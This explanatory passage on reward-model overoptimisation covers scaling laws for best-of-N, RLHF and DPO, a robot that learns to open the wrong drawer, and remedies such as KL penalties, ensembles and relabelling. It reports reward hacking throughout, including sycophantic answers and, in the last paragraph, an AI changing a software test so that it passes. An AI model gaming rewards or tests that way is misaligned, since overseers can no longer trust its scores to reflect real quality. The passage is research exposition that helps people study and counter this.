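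The coefficient $a$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce that improvement. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 or about 1,400 samples per prompt. By a KL divergence of 25, the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

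Larger proxies were more robust. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was almost the same for every size of proxy, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More labels also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times did not help.

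Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach a similar result, about ten times as much by Lambert's reading of these curves. Best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts where the last one ended. We therefore can't assume that a KL divergence that is safe for one method is safe for the other. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

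### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in true value is then a fixed share of the gain in proxy score:

$$\text{true gain}=\text{proxy gain}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true value})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

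If the error has half the variance of the true value, a proxy gain of 3 comes with a true gain of 2. The true value rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. Since the gold score did fall, the errors either had some other distribution or were related to the responses.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then produces answers longer than any in that data, and at those lengths the extra text makes them worse.

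### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence that developers allow, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

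Either the number of comparisons or the KL budget, whichever is smaller, limits how much the policy can improve. Collecting more comparisons does not help if the KL budget keeps the policy from moving further, and a larger budget does not help if there are too few comparisons.

#### The two parts of the proof

The proof uses a simplified world in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses usable, so a larger $p$ means that labels carry over better from one prompt to another. The gain over a policy that ignores rewards, $\Delta$, then satisfies

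$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first part of the proof uses the KL budget $K$ to bound $\Delta$. A standard inequality from information theory gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Intuitively, a divergence of $K$ lets a policy be about as selective as picking the best of $e^K$ random responses, and the best of that many normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above the mean.

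The labels from $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different responses and contain no information about any others. Only about $2pM$ of these responses are usable for a given prompt. Even with their exact rewards, a policy could do no better than pick the best of them, and the highest of $2pM$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log(2pM)}$.

To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which ranks them completely. With $M = 300{,}000$ comparisons, this ranks 774 responses. The policy draws a random subset of the usable responses, with its size set by the KL budget, and picks the highest-ranked one. When both budgets are large, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound. If the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the gain still grows at the same rate, but it may take more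 comparisons before that rate appears.

In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by about 2.3. The theory does not give the budget itself, because that depends on $p$, which nobody has measured for a real dataset.

#### The experiment

The gold model had 70 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, generated 600 responses to each, and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose among 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They measured each proxy by the highest gold score its chosen responses reached at any strength of optimisation.

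The researchers fitted the results with a constant plus a multiple of each candidate function. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation each fit explains. In the rows with noisy labels, about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's ranking. "Reweighting" is the exponential formula from the three-response example, applied to the 8,192 responses.

| Proxy | Labels | Optimisation | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt M$ | $M$ |
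|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

These results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. $\log M$ fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better for the two larger proxies with exact labels, by a small but statistically significant margin.

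Either way, returns diminish quickly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. A further hundredfold increase, to 30 million, would add 59% as much improvement as the first if improvement scales with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and 74% as much if it scales with $\log M$.

Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts. The smallest covered only two, and some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts instead of more comparisons. The researchers trained no policy, and they used the gold score to find each proxy's best strength of optimisation, which a developer without a gold model cannot do. The gold rewards were not normally distributed for the four prompts they examined, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not fully met.

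#### The gold model is also a proxy

Both experiments measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model. They don't measure how far the labels depart from people's true preferences, as when labellers choose a response that only appears to do what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models may have correlated errors. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate confident answers, a policy can exploit this without lowering the gold score. Quality as judged by real people might start falling earlier than these curves suggest.

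### Overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation occurs with DPO even though it doesn't use a separate reward model to score new responses. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

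The three methods differ only in the loss they apply to $z$, the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses:

| Method | Loss | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(z)$ | None: a wider gap always lowers the loss |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 1 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | Any gap of at least 1 |

With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When $\beta$ was small, the policy often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. IPO was the least affected, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no decline. This fits the table, since IPO is the only one of the three that penalises a gap for being too wide. The 1-billion-parameter models moved furthest from the reference model and began to decline almost immediately.

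Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as their formula, so the result supports the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula.

The policies also exploited features other than length. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to DPO's training, the policy still declined, perhaps more than without the correction. The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward was almost unrelated to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

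The explanation for DPO has to differ from the one for ordinary RLHF, since DPO does not optimise the policy against a separate proxy. DPO can move probability to responses that nobody has labelled, because many policies fit the same labels equally well. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model. One labeller prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of the first two by the same factor. A policy that gives them 50% each meets that condition, but so does one that gives them 0.5% each and the third response 99%.

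This can happen without disagreement. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues trained a network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. With each of the three methods, the trained network gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

### Judges under pressure

There is less evidence about judges that write or reason. The studies described in earlier sections compare the final policies trained against different judges, but do not measure how quality changes as optimisation gets stronger.

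There are reasons to expect the same pattern. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that every such evaluator reduces a rich set of goals to a simpler signal, so good and bad responses can get the same score. An AI judge adds another layer of approximation, and a policy can learn the particular blind spots of the judge it is trained against.

The rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of overoptimisation. Training raised the rubric scores of medical answers, but strong models rated the original policy's answers better overall.

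Agnihotri and Kapoor found a more encouraging result with a calibrated judge that scored mathematical answers without seeing the solutions. They compared the judge's scores with the correct answers on all 25,600 responses that the policy wrote during training, and the gap did not widen. On the hardest test problems, the policy's score rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. But training lasted only 100 steps, so it may have ended before any decline began. The policy was also small, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge.

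### When success and failure rise together

All of these curves show harm only as a fall in true quality, but a proxy can also do harm while quality is still rising. In the three-response example, the probability of C rises from 2% to 7% before the average true value starts to fall.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in robotics. They trained a robot policy to open the middle of several drawers, using Robometer, a reward model that judges success from camera images. After training, the robot succeeded more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. For comparison, they trained the same policy using the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

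| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

A second reward model had a similar effect. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

The usual tests of a reward model did not reveal this fault. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of the failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%.

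Opening the wrong drawer became more common because it scored higher than the behaviour it replaced, which was mostly doing very little. It did not need to score higher than success. Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that can be run before training. Developers collect the starting policy's attempts, sort them by outcome, and check whether any kind of failure scores higher than the outcomes it competes with.

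In a second task, the robot had to stack a particular cube. They used the test to predict in which of three cube arrangements training would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often. The rate of wrong-cube stacking rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not rise in the other two. The test requires someone to think of the relevant failures in advance, which is easier for a drawer task than for open-ended writing.

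### Remedies

#### Limiting the distance from the reference model

The most common remedy is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence from the reference model, runs with a penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without one, but the same gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

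A penalty therefore helps only if it stops the policy in about the right place. In the three-response example, the best stopping point is a KL divergence of about 0.6, but developers cannot find it from the proxy scores. They have to measure true quality separately at several points during training, for instance by asking people to compare samples from saved versions of the policy.

Even a strict KL limit can fail if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. Kwa and colleagues (2024) identified this problem. Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates a response by more than $t$ points is $1/t^2$, whatever the response's true quality. An error above one million points then has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that moves just 0.1% of its probability to such responses raises its average proxy score by about 1,000 points or more.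 The KL divergence is only

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-12}}\approx 0.02$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for this is 0.001 points. The policy's true quality is almost unchanged, so the optimisation has increased only the proxy's average error. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by at most 0.2 points.

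This extreme case cannot occur when the proxy's scores have a limited range, as with a judge that outputs a probability. If scores run from 0 to 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 can raise the average score by at most 0.1. Ordinary overoptimisation can still occur at larger divergences, as in the three-response example, where every score lies between 0 and 1.

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and use the proxy only to choose among its responses. Gans favours this when goals vary between users or change over time, because a policy trained heavily for one goal stops producing responses that would suit another. Developers may still select a response that the proxy overrates, but they can replace a faulty proxy without retraining the policy. The disadvantage is that the policy must generate many responses to every prompt.

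#### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. To be cautious, developers can use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. In the three-response example, suppose a second reward model gives A and B the same scores as the first but gives C only 0.45. If the lowest score is the reward, C falls to last place and training does not push the policy towards it.

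This protection depends on the models making different mistakes. If each of five models independently has a 10% chance of overrating a bad response, all five will overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. But if the labels cause every model to overrate the same 5% of bad responses, an ensemble of any size will overrate them too. Reward models trained on the same labels, or built from the same language model, are likely to share some errors.

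Aouad and colleagues cite two studies, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024) and *Helping or Herding?* (2023), as evidence that ensembles reduce the harm. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, concludes that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", because the policy can still exploit errors that all the members share.

#### Fresh labels

Another remedy is to pause training, collect labels on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. This directs labelling effort to the proxy's current mistakes. In the three-response example, 4% of random pairs from the starting policy compare C with another response. At a strength of 100, 36% do, so labellers are about nine times as likely to see a pair that reveals the error.

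Gao and colleagues calculated how much this might help. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, their formula becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

The new term, $b\,d\log k$, is the benefit of relabelling. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.4, the gold score with one reward model peaks at 1.8, when $d$ is about 4.5. With four rounds over the same distance, the gold score would reach 4.3.

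This is only a prediction, and probably an optimistic one. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. According to the formula, four rounds would multiply the highest attainable gold score by four, and a hundred rounds would multiply it by a hundred. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become very short.

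Experiments support updating the reward model as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues got worse results in their early experiments when they collected all the comparisons at the start, and the reward model of Cui and colleagues became less accurate unless it was also trained on the policy's new responses. But fresh labels can't fix faults in the labelling itself. If people keep preferring flattering answers, as some ChatGPT users did in April 2025, each new reward model will learn to give those answers high scores too.

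#### Checkable rewards

Where a program can verify success, developers can replace the learned proxy or combine it with the check. In the robot experiment, using the simulator's record of success avoided nearly all of the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Developers can also repair a learned reward without a perfect check. Luo and colleagues edited the camera images so that every object not named in the instruction appeared in its original place, then had Robometer score the edited images, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

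A check that gives only right or wrong leaves the policy nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this on 1,758 mathematics problems that the starting policy usually got wrong. Training with the correct answers gave a score of 75.3% on the standard test, compared with 74.1% for training with their judge alone. Adding partial credit for failed attempts to the correct-answer reward, based on the judge's estimate of where the first error occurred, gave 75.7%. These differences are too small to establish which reward is best.

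Checkable rewards are still proxies. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a sound proof and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. An AI system that can edit files may be able to pass a software test by changing the test. No program can check most of the qualities that preference models were built to judge, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story is moving.
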